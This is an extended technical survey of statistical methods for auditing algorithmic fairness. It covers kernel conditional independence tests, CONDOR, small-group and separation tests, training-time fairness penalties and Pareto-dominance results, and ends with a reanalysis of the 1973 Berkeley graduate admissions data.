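When A and R are conditionally independent, the two noise terms are unrelated. To create dependence, the program gives them a correlation of sin(βW), which averages zero and changes sign as W varies, more rapidly for larger β. In each run, the program fitted the regressions on 200 or 1,000 records and tested independence on 200 others at the 5% level, with 500 runs per setting. With 1,000 training records, the false rejection rate stayed under control for every kernel length ℓ, which determines how close two values of W must be to count as similar. With 200 training records, the rate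 rose sharply for some lengths.

The test uses residuals, the parts of A and R that the regressions on W do not explain. If both regressions predict 0.05 too low around some value of W, every residual there is 0.05 too high. The true noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the residuals there appear to have a correlation of about 0.2. Fitted curves are usually smooth, so records with similar values of W have similar errors. KCI measures whether the products of residuals agree among similar records, and these shared errors make them agree.

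Adding test records does not reduce these errors and can make false rejections more likely, because KCI's threshold shrinks as the test sample grows but the bias from the regressions does not. He et al. show that the bias has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the size of the test sample. If both regressions have errors of similar size, the bias grows with the fourth power of that size, so a test sample 100 times as large requires regressions about three times as accurate just to keep the bias from growing relative to the threshold.

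A second simulation held three variables fixed, with 200 training records, 200 test records and 100 runs. In one version, A, R and the correlation between their noise terms all depended on the same variable, while in the other, each depended on a different variable.

| | False rejections | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same variable | 21% | 0% |
| Different variables | 10% | 8% |

When both regressions predict from the same variable, they tend to make errors in the same places, and these errors look like dependence. Many audits resemble this version, since the share of women and the approval rate may both vary with income. The test's perfect detection rate in this version overstates its ability to detect dependence, because the errors that cause false rejections also add to the apparent dependence when real dependence exists. With only 100 runs, the 10% figure is not far outside the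 range a valid test could produce by chance, but the 21% figure is far outside it.

### Why tuning for power raises false alarms

The kernel length has a large effect on what KCI can detect. With β = 3 and perfect regressions, the quantity that KCI estimates is about 300 times as large at ℓ = 0.3 as at ℓ = 3, according to He and colleagues' formula. They compared three tests at this β, over 100 runs for each training size. The generalised covariance measure rarely rejected independence falsely, but it failed to detect the dependence because positive and negative correlations cancelled. KCI also missed the dependence often with a standard kernel length, but much less often when they chose the length that maximised estimated power on the training records.

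But if the regressions are poor, this tuning may choose a kernel that detects their errors. Testing on separate records does not prevent this, because the same fitted curves produce the residuals in both parts of the data. In a test of plain independence, shuffling the labels would keep the false rejection rate at 5% whatever kernel the tuning chose, but KCI has no such safeguard and relies on an approximate threshold.

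In the simulation with three variables, tuning slightly lowered the false rejection rate when A, R and the correlation all depended on the same variable, probably because the tuned kernel ignored the other two. When they depended on different variables, tuning could raise the rate if the regressions had not been trained for long enough.

### CONDOR, an audit of opaque rankings

CONDOR, Ferrara's method for auditing rankings whose formula is hidden, combines the residuals of KCI with the p-value of the conditional randomisation test:

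1. For every pair of people, compute how similar they are in their features, in their protected attributes and in their ranks.
2. Use a kernel regression on the features to remove from the last two sets of similarities whatever the features explain.
3. Convert the remaining similarities into distances, and compute the distance correlation. This score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when people who are far apart in their protected attributes also tend to be far apart in rank.
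4. Draw 1,000 artificial sets of protected attributes from a fitted model of these attributes given the features, and compare the real score with the artificial ones.

The fourth step gives some protection against the problem that affects KCI, because the real and artificial scores go through the same kernel regression and its errors affect both. The test's validity now depends mainly on the model of the protected attributes.

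Ferrara compared CONDOR in three settings with KCI and two other measures of conditional dependence, partial distance correlation and conditional mutual information. The first setting used 1,000 simulated people, with either five features and two protected attributes or ten features and five protected attributes. A weight between 0 and 1 set how strongly the protected attributes directly influenced the ranking. CONDOR gave high p-values when the weight was zero and low or borderline ones otherwise. KCI rejected independence in two cases where the weight was zero, both with ten features, which make regression harder. Partial distance correlation rejected independence in almost every case. Conditional mutual information, whose p-values came from the same redrawing procedure as CONDOR's, did about as well as CONDOR.

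These results are presented as heatmaps of p-values instead of rejection rates over many runs, so they do not give CONDOR's error rate. A valid test at the 5% level still rejects about one time in 20 when independence holds, so a heatmap with only a handful of independent cases could easily contain no false rejections.

The second setting used real features from the COMPAS data (6,172 defendants) and the Adult data. Ferrara trained one model to predict the recorded target from the features and another to predict it from the protected attributes, then combined the two predictions into a ranking using a known weight. CONDOR, KCI and partial distance correlation all tended to reject more strongly as the weight on the protected attributes rose, while conditional mutual information did not. When Ferrara replaced the protected attribute with random noise as a control, CONDOR correctly found no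 dependence, but KCI and partial distance correlation wrongly rejected independence. The control is an easy case for CONDOR because random noise is unrelated to the features, whereas real race or sex may be much harder to model.

The third setting treated the recorded target in five datasets as the ranking. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race in the Adult data showed a direct influence. The correct answers for these datasets are unknown. The target in the Adult data is a person's recorded income, not a classifier's decision, so the finding concerns dependence between race (A) and income (Y) given the other features.

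### Inferring causes from two tests

Ferrara combines CONDOR with a test of plain independence and interprets the four possible results causally:

| | Independent given the features | Dependent given the features |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent overall** | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| **Dependent overall** | Indirect influence, through the features | Direct influence |

The interpretation depends on the assumptions that the features influence the ranking, that the ranking does not influence the features, and that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. These assumptions are reasonable for many audits but not sufficient.

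The lender's second classifier gives women a bonus that exactly offsets men's higher incomes. It satisfies all three and still belongs in the "impossible" cell. The proof assumes that independent variables have no open path between them, which is guaranteed only under faithfulness. An auditor who dismissed the result as a statistical error would overlook a real bonus for women.

A hidden common cause of the features and the decision can lead an auditor using the table to infer direct influence where there is none. In the example of the loan officers who preferred better-educated applicants, an auditor without data on education would find that sex and approval are dependent given income, and usually without conditioning on income as well. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that sex directly influences approval. The proof does not cover this case. The problem disappears if the auditor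 has data on every input the decision-maker used other than the protected attribute.

Weak tests can also put a ranking in the wrong cell, since a failure to reject counts as independence in the table. In the COMPAS rankings with known weights, the methods detected no influence whenever the weight on the protected attributes was below 0.5. These are missed detections, because any weight above zero is a direct influence, though Ferrara counts them as correct because the influence was small. At intermediate weights, some results fell in the cell for indirect influence, even though the program had added a direct one.

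### Small groups

Auditors often want to compare groups defined by several attributes at once, such as Hispanic women under 25. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test demographic parity for such groups by comparing the approval rate in one group with the rate among everyone else. If there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test.

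The Wald test is unreliable when a group is very small. If the lender refuses all three people in a group, the group's estimated approval rate is zero, and so is its estimated variance, p(1 − p)/n. If the lender also approves 40% of a large number of other people, the Wald test will treat the gap as almost certainly real. But even if the group's true approval rate were 40%, all three people would be refused about 22% of the time by chance.

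The Bayesian test starts from a flat prior, under which all combinations of the underlying probabilities are equally plausible, and updates it with the counts. For three refusals, the 95% interval for the group's approval rate runs from about 1% to 60%. This includes 40%, so the test does not reject.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If the lender refuses all n members of a group, the upper end of the interval is

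1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1)).

When the lender approves only 10% of everyone else, this has to fall below 0.1 before the test can reject, which first happens at n = 35. Ferrara and colleagues report the same minimum. For a group of ten, the number of refusals needed depends on the overall refusal rate:

| Refused in the whole population | Refusals needed in a group of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
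| 50% | 9 |

They also compared their tests with a common rule that treats any gap above ten percentage points as unfair. They trained classifiers on the COMPAS and Adult data, using 20 random splits into training and test records. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule indicated unfairness in about half the splits, while their test never did. For one large Adult group, the rule missed a small gap that their test detected. These comparisons do not measure error rates because the true gaps are unknown. Their test may have found no unfairness in the small group because it lacked power.

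Testing conditional parity makes the problem worse, because the auditor has to divide each group again by income or another allowed variable. The number of tests also grows. The COMPAS data have six categories of race, three of age and two of sex, which make 36 groups. If the classifier treated all 36 groups fairly and each test had a 5% false rejection rate, the auditor would still expect about two false rejections.

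### Checking separation with two tests

Even a single criterion can require more than one test. To check separation, an auditor may compare men's and women's approval rates among repayers and again among defaulters, each time at the 5% level, and report a violation if either test rejects. Repayers and defaulters are different people, so the two tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false rejection is

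1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

*Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this figure with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting. The table gives the results in the lender's terms, and its last column is for a version of the test that uses pairs of people.

| True gap among repayers; among defaulters | Violations reported, 1,000 people | Violations reported, 2,000 people | Violations reported, 2,000 pairs |
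|---|---|---|---|
| None; none | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| None; 8 points | 48% | 73% | 50% |
| 8 points; 8 points the other way | 79% | 97% | 73% |
| 5 points; 10 points the other way | 79% | 97% | 82% |

Doubling the number of people improves the power but leaves the false rejection rate at almost 10%. Running each test at the 2.5% level would lower that rate to 4.9%. It would also reduce the power, for example from about 47% to 36% with 1,000 people and a gap of 8 points among defaulters only. Another remedy is to add the squares of the two test statistics and compare the sum with 5.99, the threshold for a chi-squared test with two strata.

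### Tests without recorded outcomes

Separation is conditional on the target, so it is hard to test when nobody has recorded the target. Xi and colleagues propose asking people to compare pairs instead, for instance by judging which of two applicants is more likely to repay, because comparisons are often easier and more consistent than individual labels. For pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, their test computes how often the classifier approves the repayer and refuses the defaulter. When the target and decision each have two values, separation holds if this share is the same for all four combinations of sexes.

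When half of all applicants repay, half of the pairs contain two repayers or two defaulters, and the test cannot use them. The auditor therefore needs about twice as many pairs as labelled individuals for similar power, as the table shows. The simulated comparisons were always correct, but a person's judgement of who will repay may depend on the applicants' sex.

Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, need no judgements about individuals or pairs. They use two samples with different proportions of each outcome. Suppose a lender knows that 80% of borrowers at one branch repay and 50% at another, but not who they are. The classifier approves 60% of borrowers at the first branch and 45% at the second. If repayers at the two branches are alike, and defaulters are too, the approval rate among repayers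 must be

(0.5 × 60% − 0.2 × 45%) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 70%.

The same subtraction gives the share of repayers who are approved women, and the other quantities needed to test independence among repayers. Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies chance variation, and this effect grows as the two repayment rates get closer. Hirose and colleagues build kernel tests on this idea, for known or estimated proportions, and report that the tests controlled both false rejections and missed dependence in their experiments. But the subtraction gives the wrong answer, however large the samples are, if repayers at one branch differ from repayers at the other.

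### Whether real data resemble the simulations

A simulated error rate applies to data generated in the same way as the simulation's. In the simulations by He and colleagues, the variables follow a cosine and an exponential curve, and in Ferrara's first setting the scores are weighted sums. A real lender's approval rates may change abruptly at certain incomes, or depend on combinations of features that a regression misses. Simulations cannot show how common such patterns are.

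He and colleagues reran a test of whether a given region of a face helps predict a person's age when the rest of the photograph is known. With a neural network pretrained on a large collection of other images, the p-values stayed above 5%. When they trained the same network from scratch, its age predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region, even though the photographs and the question were the same. Nobody knows whether the regions add information about age, so the experiment cannot show which result was right.

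Auditors can run a simulation closer to their own data by redrawing each applicant's sex from a fitted model, as in the conditional randomisation test, and repeating the whole audit on several hundred such files. Sex and decision are conditionally independent in these files by construction, so if the test rejected conditional independence in well over 5% of them, it would be unreliable for this lender. A rate near 5% is weaker evidence that the test is reliable, because the fitted model may be too simple. If the real share of women drops suddenly above £50,000 and the model smooths out the drop, the test's regressions will fit the artificial files more easily than the real one.

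## Benchmark experiments: enforcing independence and what it costs

Developers can also aim for the independence that an auditor tests for when they design a classifier. They can alter the training data until the independence holds, choose features that are consistent with it, or add a penalty during training for violating it.

### Repairing the training data

Capuchin, the system built by Salimi and colleagues, adds and removes rows until the recorded target is independent of the forbidden variables given the allowed ones. It works separately within each stratum of people with the same allowed values. There are three versions of the repair:

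- Independent coupling replaces each count with the one that independence predicts. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at some income repaid, the repaired data contain 50 repayers of each sex.
- Matrix factorisation searches for the closest table of counts in which the target has the same distribution at every value of the forbidden variables.
- The MaxSAT version writes the problem as a list of logical conditions and gives it to a solver. Some conditions are compulsory: if a stratum contains a man who repaid and a woman who defaulted, it must also contain a man who defaulted and a woman who repaid. The others ask the solver to keep existing rows and add no new ones, and it satisfies as many of these as it can.

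The smallest repair that makes sex and repayment independent is not always the most useful. Suppose an income stratum contains three men who repaid, two men who defaulted and two women who repaid. Deleting one repayer of each sex and adding a woman who defaulted would achieve independence in three changes. Deleting the two defaulters would achieve it in two, but would leave the classifier no defaults to learn from at that income.

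Salimi and colleagues tried the repairs on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and marital status as a forbidden variable. Occupation, education, age and working hours were among the allowed variables. Marital status matters because the income column reports household income for married people, and the file contains more married men than married women. They trained three kinds of classifier on repaired data and tested them on unrepaired data. Their measure of bias compared the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same allowed values. A partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

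Dropping sex and marital status reduced bias about as well as the repairs did, but accuracy was much lower. This comparison makes the repairs look better than they are, because a classifier trained on data in which the independence held exactly should do no better than one trained without those variables. Salimi and colleagues attribute the repairs' higher accuracy to having enforced the independence only approximately.

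An experiment on the COMPAS data compared Capuchin with two older methods that aim at demographic parity. The older methods made the overall rates for the two racial groups more alike but increased the racial gap among people with similar criminal records, although the increase was not always statistically significant. Enforcing demographic parity can therefore worsen violations of the conditional independence that is relevant here.

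A repaired dataset describes a hypothetical population. Its fairness guarantee carries over to real applicants if the distribution of sex and the forbidden variables, given the allowed variables, is the same for those applicants as in the repaired data. Independent coupling preserves this distribution exactly, while the other two versions preserve it only approximately.

### Choosing features with independence tests

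Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, leave the rows alone and ask which features a developer can safely add to the allowed ones. Their method has two phases:

1. Keep a feature if it is independent of the protected attribute given some subset of the allowed variables. The lender's debts column passes, because debts are unrelated to sex.
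2. Keep any other feature that is independent of the target, given the allowed variables and the features from the first phase. First names pass if they do not help to predict repayment, because the best possible classifier would ignore them.

If staff recorded women's defaults sooner than men's, first names would fail both tests.

A faster version tests many features together. If the whole group passes, the program keeps all of it. Otherwise it splits the group randomly in half and tests each half the same way. When few features are biased, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

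The table shows the results on real datasets. Dependence here means conditional mutual information given the allowed variables, which is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Tests, one feature at a time | Tests, in groups | Dependence of recorded target | Dependence of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, race (one allowed variable) | 343 | 247 | 0.015 | 0.0 |
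| Medical survey, race (two allowed variables) | 420 | 390 | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| German credit, age | 525 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | 257 | 83 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Adult, sex | 125 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

On the Adult data, a third of the dependence remained.

Testing features in groups also prevents some false rejections. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, testing features one at a time wrongly discarded about 47 safe ones, while grouped testing discarded fewer than five.

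Missing a real dependence is the more serious mistake, because a feature is selected whenever the test fails to reject independence, so a weak test will let biased features through. Galhotra and colleagues use a significance threshold of 1% by default. A low threshold helps an auditor avoid false accusations, but here it makes it easier for features to be selected. They report that results were stable for thresholds between 1% and 5%.

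The second phase also relies on the classifier being the best possible one. In the experiments, the trained classifiers gave weight to several features from that phase, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover these classifiers.

The grouped test can also lead to wrong selections when faithfulness fails. Suppose one feature is a fair coin toss, and another matches the toss for men and differs from it for women. Each feature is independent of sex, but together they reveal a person's sex. The grouped test would detect the dependence, split the pair, and then accept both features separately.

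Selecting features has the advantage of not tying the classifier to an altered dataset. When Galhotra and colleagues changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the target in the test data, the gap in error rates between groups stayed at zero for their feature selection method but rose by up to 15% for earlier methods that alter the training data.

### Penalising dependence during training

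Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × conditional dependence.

A larger λ gives more weight to fairness. To measure the dependence, they train three neural networks together. An encoder turns each person's data into a summary, Z. A predictor uses Z to predict the target, and an adversary uses Z and the allowed variables to guess the protected attribute. With A coded 0 or 1, the penalty is the largest value that the adversary can achieve for

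E[A × P(A = 0 | W) × h(Z, W)] − E[(1 − A) × P(A = 1 | W) × h(Z, W)],

where h is its guess, between 0 and 1. The weights stop the adversary from gaining anything by knowing which sex is more common at an income. If three-quarters of applicants at some income are women, each woman has a weight of 1/4 and each man a weight of 3/4. The penalty is zero only if Z ⊥ A | W, and any decision based on Z alone then satisfies conditional parity.

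Because the adversary also receives income as an input, gaps of opposite signs do not cancel. In the earlier sample, 60% of men and 40% of women were approved at low incomes, and these rates were reversed at high incomes. If Z were the decision, the adversary could predict "man" for approved applicants at low incomes and for refused applicants at high incomes. Each band would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the penalty would be 0.05.

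Training alternates between one update of the encoder and predictor to lower the total loss and several updates of the adversary to raise the penalty. The encoder is then frozen while the predictor is trained a little further.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with values of λ from 0.1 to 20 and five runs for each:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Allowed variable | Target |
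|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Occupation (14 values) | High income |
| Dutch census | Sex | Education (7 values) | Prestigious occupation |
| COMPAS | Race | Charge degree (2 values) | Reoffending |

They mainly compared the new penalty with an earlier adversarial method, which they adapted to conditional parity themselves. On COMPAS, the new penalty gave better accuracy at the same level of fairness. On the other two datasets the trade-offs were similar, but the new penalty could reach smaller fairness gaps, especially on Adult. The adversarial method was at a disadvantage because its adversary was not given the allowed variable.

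An adversary that is too weak will detect little dependence even when there is a lot, much like a test with low power. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) presents a more recent method that doesn't use an adversary. It enforces separation, R ⊥ A | Y, with a penalty computed directly from the classifier's predictions in each training batch. Among people with the same target, the program averages the predictions for each group and measures how far each average is from the overall average. This gives an estimate of the conditional mutual information I(R; A | Y).

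The direct estimate works when the target and the protected attribute are categories, but it tends to be too high in small batches. For a classifier that outputs categories, the excess is approximately

(number of targets) × (number of outputs − 1) × (number of groups − 1) / (2 × batch size).

With two targets, two outputs and two groups, this is 1 divided by the batch size. With 20 occupations as both targets and outputs, and nine racial groups, it is 1,520 divided by the batch size, which requires much larger batches.

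Xu compared the penalty with adversarial and other methods on Adult, COMPAS, bank marketing records, photographs of faces and American census data. The penalty generally gave a smoother trade-off and did well close to exact separation, but it was not always the best method. On Adult, FairDRO did slightly better when Xu evaluated predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions.

On the photographs, several methods appeared fair after a cut-off turned their probabilities into decisions, even though the probabilities still depended on the protected attribute. An audit of the decisions can miss this dependence, and changing the cut-off later could make the decisions unfair.

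### Policies that are worse for every stated goal

Accuracy is only one way to measure the cost of fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that can admit only a certain share of its applicants. Everyone involved wants more graduates, and some also want more students from an under-represented racial group. The value of admitting an applicant is

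P(graduates if admitted | test score, race) + λ × (1 for the under-represented group, 0 otherwise),

where λ is zero or positive and differs from person to person. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, a policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy within the same admissions limit is better for all these people, whatever their λ.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
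| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates among applicants with the same allowed variables and the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected |
| Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness | No change in admission rates when race changes along the forbidden paths |
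| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share in each group who would have graduated if admitted |

For almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that meets any of the first three conditions is strongly Pareto dominated. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can allow an efficient policy, but it leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including the college example, where the under-represented group has a lower average graduation rate.

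Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and computed the best policy that satisfied each fairness condition. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group.

The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds. An efficient policy ranks the applicants within each group and admits those above a cut-off for that group. With two groups, there are two cut-offs to choose but three equations to satisfy: equal admission rates across groups among future graduates, equal rates across groups among everyone else, and the limit on admissions. Two cut-offs can satisfy all three only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants would undo it. A fair policy must usually depart from the efficient cut-offs, for example by rejecting some applicants who rank above others it admits from the same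 group.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on the ranking within each group. They may disagree about the relative importance of the groups.
- Each group can include applicants worth admitting.
- The value of applicants varies continuously, without many applicants tied at exactly the same value.
- For the definitions that use allowed variables, these take finitely many values, and the groups overlap on them.

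"Almost every" means that exceptions are rare among all possible distributions. The theorem does not quantify the loss, which could be small. The efficient policies generally take race into account, so they may not be available where law or principle forbids this. The theorem also does not cover the preferences of someone who values equal treatment for its own sake. A similar result holds for ordinary separation, so the problem does not come from using counterfactuals.

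### When fairness requires a lottery

The loss is greatest under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness when it conditions on all observed features. In the college example, both require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score or race.

Such a lottery is easy to improve on. Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and 250 places. A lottery would admit about 125 from each group. If test scores predict graduation well, admitting the 126 best applicants from the under-represented group and the 124 best from the other would produce more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery.

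The lender's file shows where the requirement comes from. In the earlier model of counterfactual fairness, a background factor U determines income, and men need a lower U than women to have a high income. Consider a classifier that uses only sex and income. Counterfactual fairness requires the following:

- Low-income men would also have had low incomes as women, so low-income men and low-income women must have the same approval rate.
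- High-income women would also have had high incomes as men, so these two groups must have the same approval rate.
- One-third of low-income women would have had low incomes as men, and two-thirds high incomes. Their approval rate must therefore be one-third of the rate for low-income men plus two-thirds of the rate for high-income men.

Since low-income men and women have the same rate, the last requirement holds only if high-income men have that rate too. All four rates must then be equal, even though income predicts repayment.

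Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version for features with finitely many values. Some type of applicant has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in another group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If any test score is possible after a change of race, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too.

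If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age alone, but still not by test score.

The argument fails if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same fixed amount. Cut-offs that differ by that amount would then be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the effect of race on test scores probably varies from person to person.

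### When the fair classifier is the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch reach a more favourable conclusion by asking a different question. If the training data are biased, accuracy on those data is the wrong goal, and a developer should care about accuracy in a population without the bias. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in the unbiased population, in two situations:

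- The protected attribute and the target both affected who entered the dataset, and each outcome is as common in the biased data as in the unbiased population.
- The protected attribute and the features affected who entered the dataset.

The theorem also assumes, as the results on group criteria did, a purely spurious association, in which the protected attribute helps predict the target only because of how people were selected into the data. A classifier that relies on the attribute will make worse predictions on data without that selection.

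Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data and assigned it to half the people. For people with the attribute, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with 80% probability, so that the attribute affected a feature. They then created three biased versions of the data. To build a fair predictor, they trained an ordinary model on the features and the attribute, computed each person's prediction with the attribute set to each value, and averaged the two predictions.

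| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the target | 0.828 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Selection on the target | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Selection on the features | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.868 |

The first four columns of figures give the accuracy of models trained on biased data. When the target contains errors, the fair predictor is almost six percentage points less accurate on the biased data but nearly two points more accurate on the unbiased data. A developer who had only the biased data would wrongly conclude that enforcing fairness made the predictor less accurate.

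The theorem does not cover errors in the target, so only the experiment supports this result. The fair predictor was still far less accurate than a model trained on unbiased data. The results for selection on the target match the theorem well, and selection on the features made almost no difference to any of the predictors. The figures come without margins of error, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

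In each version of the data, the fair predictor also came within half a percentage point of satisfying the group criterion that matches that version's type of bias, but missed the other two criteria by 8 to 82 points.

### Why the two results are compatible

In the college example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation, and preparation affects both test scores and graduation. Test scores therefore carry real information about graduation, even though race affects them. Under counterfactual fairness, the college cannot use this information, so it predicts graduation less accurately. Anthis and Veitch assume a purely spurious association, which rules out this kind of feature, so in their setting a fair classifier loses only accuracy that would disappear along with the spurious association.

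The theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues also excludes that setting. For path-specific fairness, it requires that an applicant's value in one group not fully determine the value the same applicant would have had in another. If changing the attribute never changes an applicant's chance of success, one value does determine the other, so the theorem does not apply.

Anthis and Veitch compare accuracy before and after removing a bias in the data, while Nilforoshan and colleagues compare graduation and diversity in a single population with a limited number of places. For the lender, the effect on accuracy depends on why women in the file repay less often. If staff recorded women's defaults sooner than men's, ignoring sex and first names could make predictions of real repayment more accurate. If lower incomes make repayment harder, ignoring income will make the predictions less accurate.

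### The price of separation

A perfect predictor always satisfies separation, so the usefulness lost by enforcing it depends on how far the available features fall short of perfect prediction. Xu measures a prediction's usefulness by I(R; Y), the information it gives about the target, and its violation of separation by I(R; A | Y). The frontier is the greatest usefulness possible at each level of violation.

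A developer can achieve levels of usefulness and violation between those of two predictors by choosing one at random for each person and recording the choice. If one predictor has a usefulness of 0.30 and a violation of 0.04, and another has 0.20 and 0, choosing each half the time gives a usefulness of 0.25 and a violation of 0.02. Xu proves that the frontier is concave when such mixing is allowed, so each further reduction in violation along it lowers usefulness by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

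How quickly usefulness falls as independence is enforced depends on the data. On the bank marketing records, removing most of the violation reduced usefulness only slightly, but removing the last part reduced it greatly. On Adult and COMPAS, usefulness fell more gradually.

Xu also proves that a trade-off between usefulness and separation is unavoidable when the features are independent of the protected attribute given the target (X ⊥ A | Y) and every group occurs at every value of the target. Under these conditions, any predictor that is more useful than the best predictor that ignores the protected attribute violates separation.

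On the Adult data, a model trained without sex as a feature barely violated separation, while one trained with it was more useful but did violate separation. Xu takes this as consistent with the theorem. But it is weak evidence that the first condition holds, because that condition concerns all the features together, not just one model's predictions. The condition clearly fails in the lender's file, where, among borrowers who repaid, 86% of the men but only 50% of the women had high incomes.

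## Observed decisions: Berkeley graduate admissions

The best-known real case in the literature on fairness is the 1973 admissions round for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. That autumn, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to 101 departments, and Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it, and demographic parity clearly fails. (Some retellings, such as *The quantification of Simpson’s paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory*, add that somebody sued the university over this. No such court case seems to exist.)

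### Comparing men and women within departments

Berkeley's departments made their own admission decisions, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for bias in each of 85 departments separately. This checks conditional parity, with department as the allowed variable. According to Quantargo's *Berkeley admissions data, 1973*, six departments had a significant gap in favour of women and four had one in favour of men, and the pooled figures, corrected for department, showed a small but significant advantage for women.

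The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes Bickel and colleagues, who conclude that the admissions committees' conduct "seems quite fair on the whole" and attribute the imbalance to "prior screening at earlier levels of the educational system".

Ten significant gaps are more than chance would usually produce. If all 85 departments treated men and women alike, and each test had a false rejection rate of 5%, about four departments would show a significant gap, and ten or more would do so only about 1% of the time. A few departments probably admitted men and women at different rates, but not consistently in favor of either sex.

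### Two tests on the six largest departments

Most later analyses use a public file on the 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments, about 35% of all applicants. *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, in the manual for the statistics program R, describes the file. The file labels the departments A to F, but this report numbers them 1 to 6.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gap, men minus women | Chi-squared |
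|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | −20 points | 17.25 |
| 2 | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −5 points | 0.25 |
| 3 | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | +3 points | 0.75 |
| 4 | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | −2 points | 0.30 |
| 5 | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | +4 points | 1.00 |
| 6 | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | −1 point | 0.38 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | +14 points | 92.2 |

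Departments 1 and 2 admitted more than 60% of their applicants, while the other four admitted about a third or fewer. About half of the men applied to departments 1 and 2, but only 7% of the women did.

The two stratified tests give different results for these counts. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers of admitted men before squaring them. Department 1 admitted about 19 fewer men than expected. The other five differences are small and have mixed signs, and the total is about 15 fewer than expected. The sum of the variances is 154.7, so the statistic is 1.52, or 1.43 with the continuity correction that many programs apply. Both values are well below the threshold of 3.84, with p-values above 0.2.

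The summed chi-squared test squares each department's difference before adding them up. Its statistic is 19.9 on six degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 12.6, so it rejects conditional independence with a p-value of about 0.003. Department 1 contributes 17.25 of the 19.9. Without it, the sum would be 2.7 on five degrees of freedom, which is consistent with conditional independence. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also finds that only department 1 has a significant difference.

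The gap in department 1 remains statistically significant after allowing for the possibility that someone searched many departments for the largest gap. Its p-value is about 0.00003, or about 0.003 after multiplying by 85, the number of departments in the original study.

Both results fit the original finding of no general pattern against women, but not the stronger claim, common in later accounts, that sex and admission were independent within departments. Bhadane and colleagues read the 1975 analysis as showing too little evidence to reject conditional independence. For the six largest departments, that is true only of the averaged test. If department and admission had no hidden common cause, the summed test would be evidence that department 1 discriminated against men.

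### How the choice of average changes the result

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook, averages the six departments' admission rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this gap also comes from department 1. Without that department, the averages are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women.

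The natural direct effect uses different weights again. If the women had applied to the same departments and each department had admitted them at the men's rate, 555 would have got in instead of 557. The effect is close to zero because few women applied to department 1, so the small gaps in departments 3 and 5, where many women applied, cancel out its large gap.

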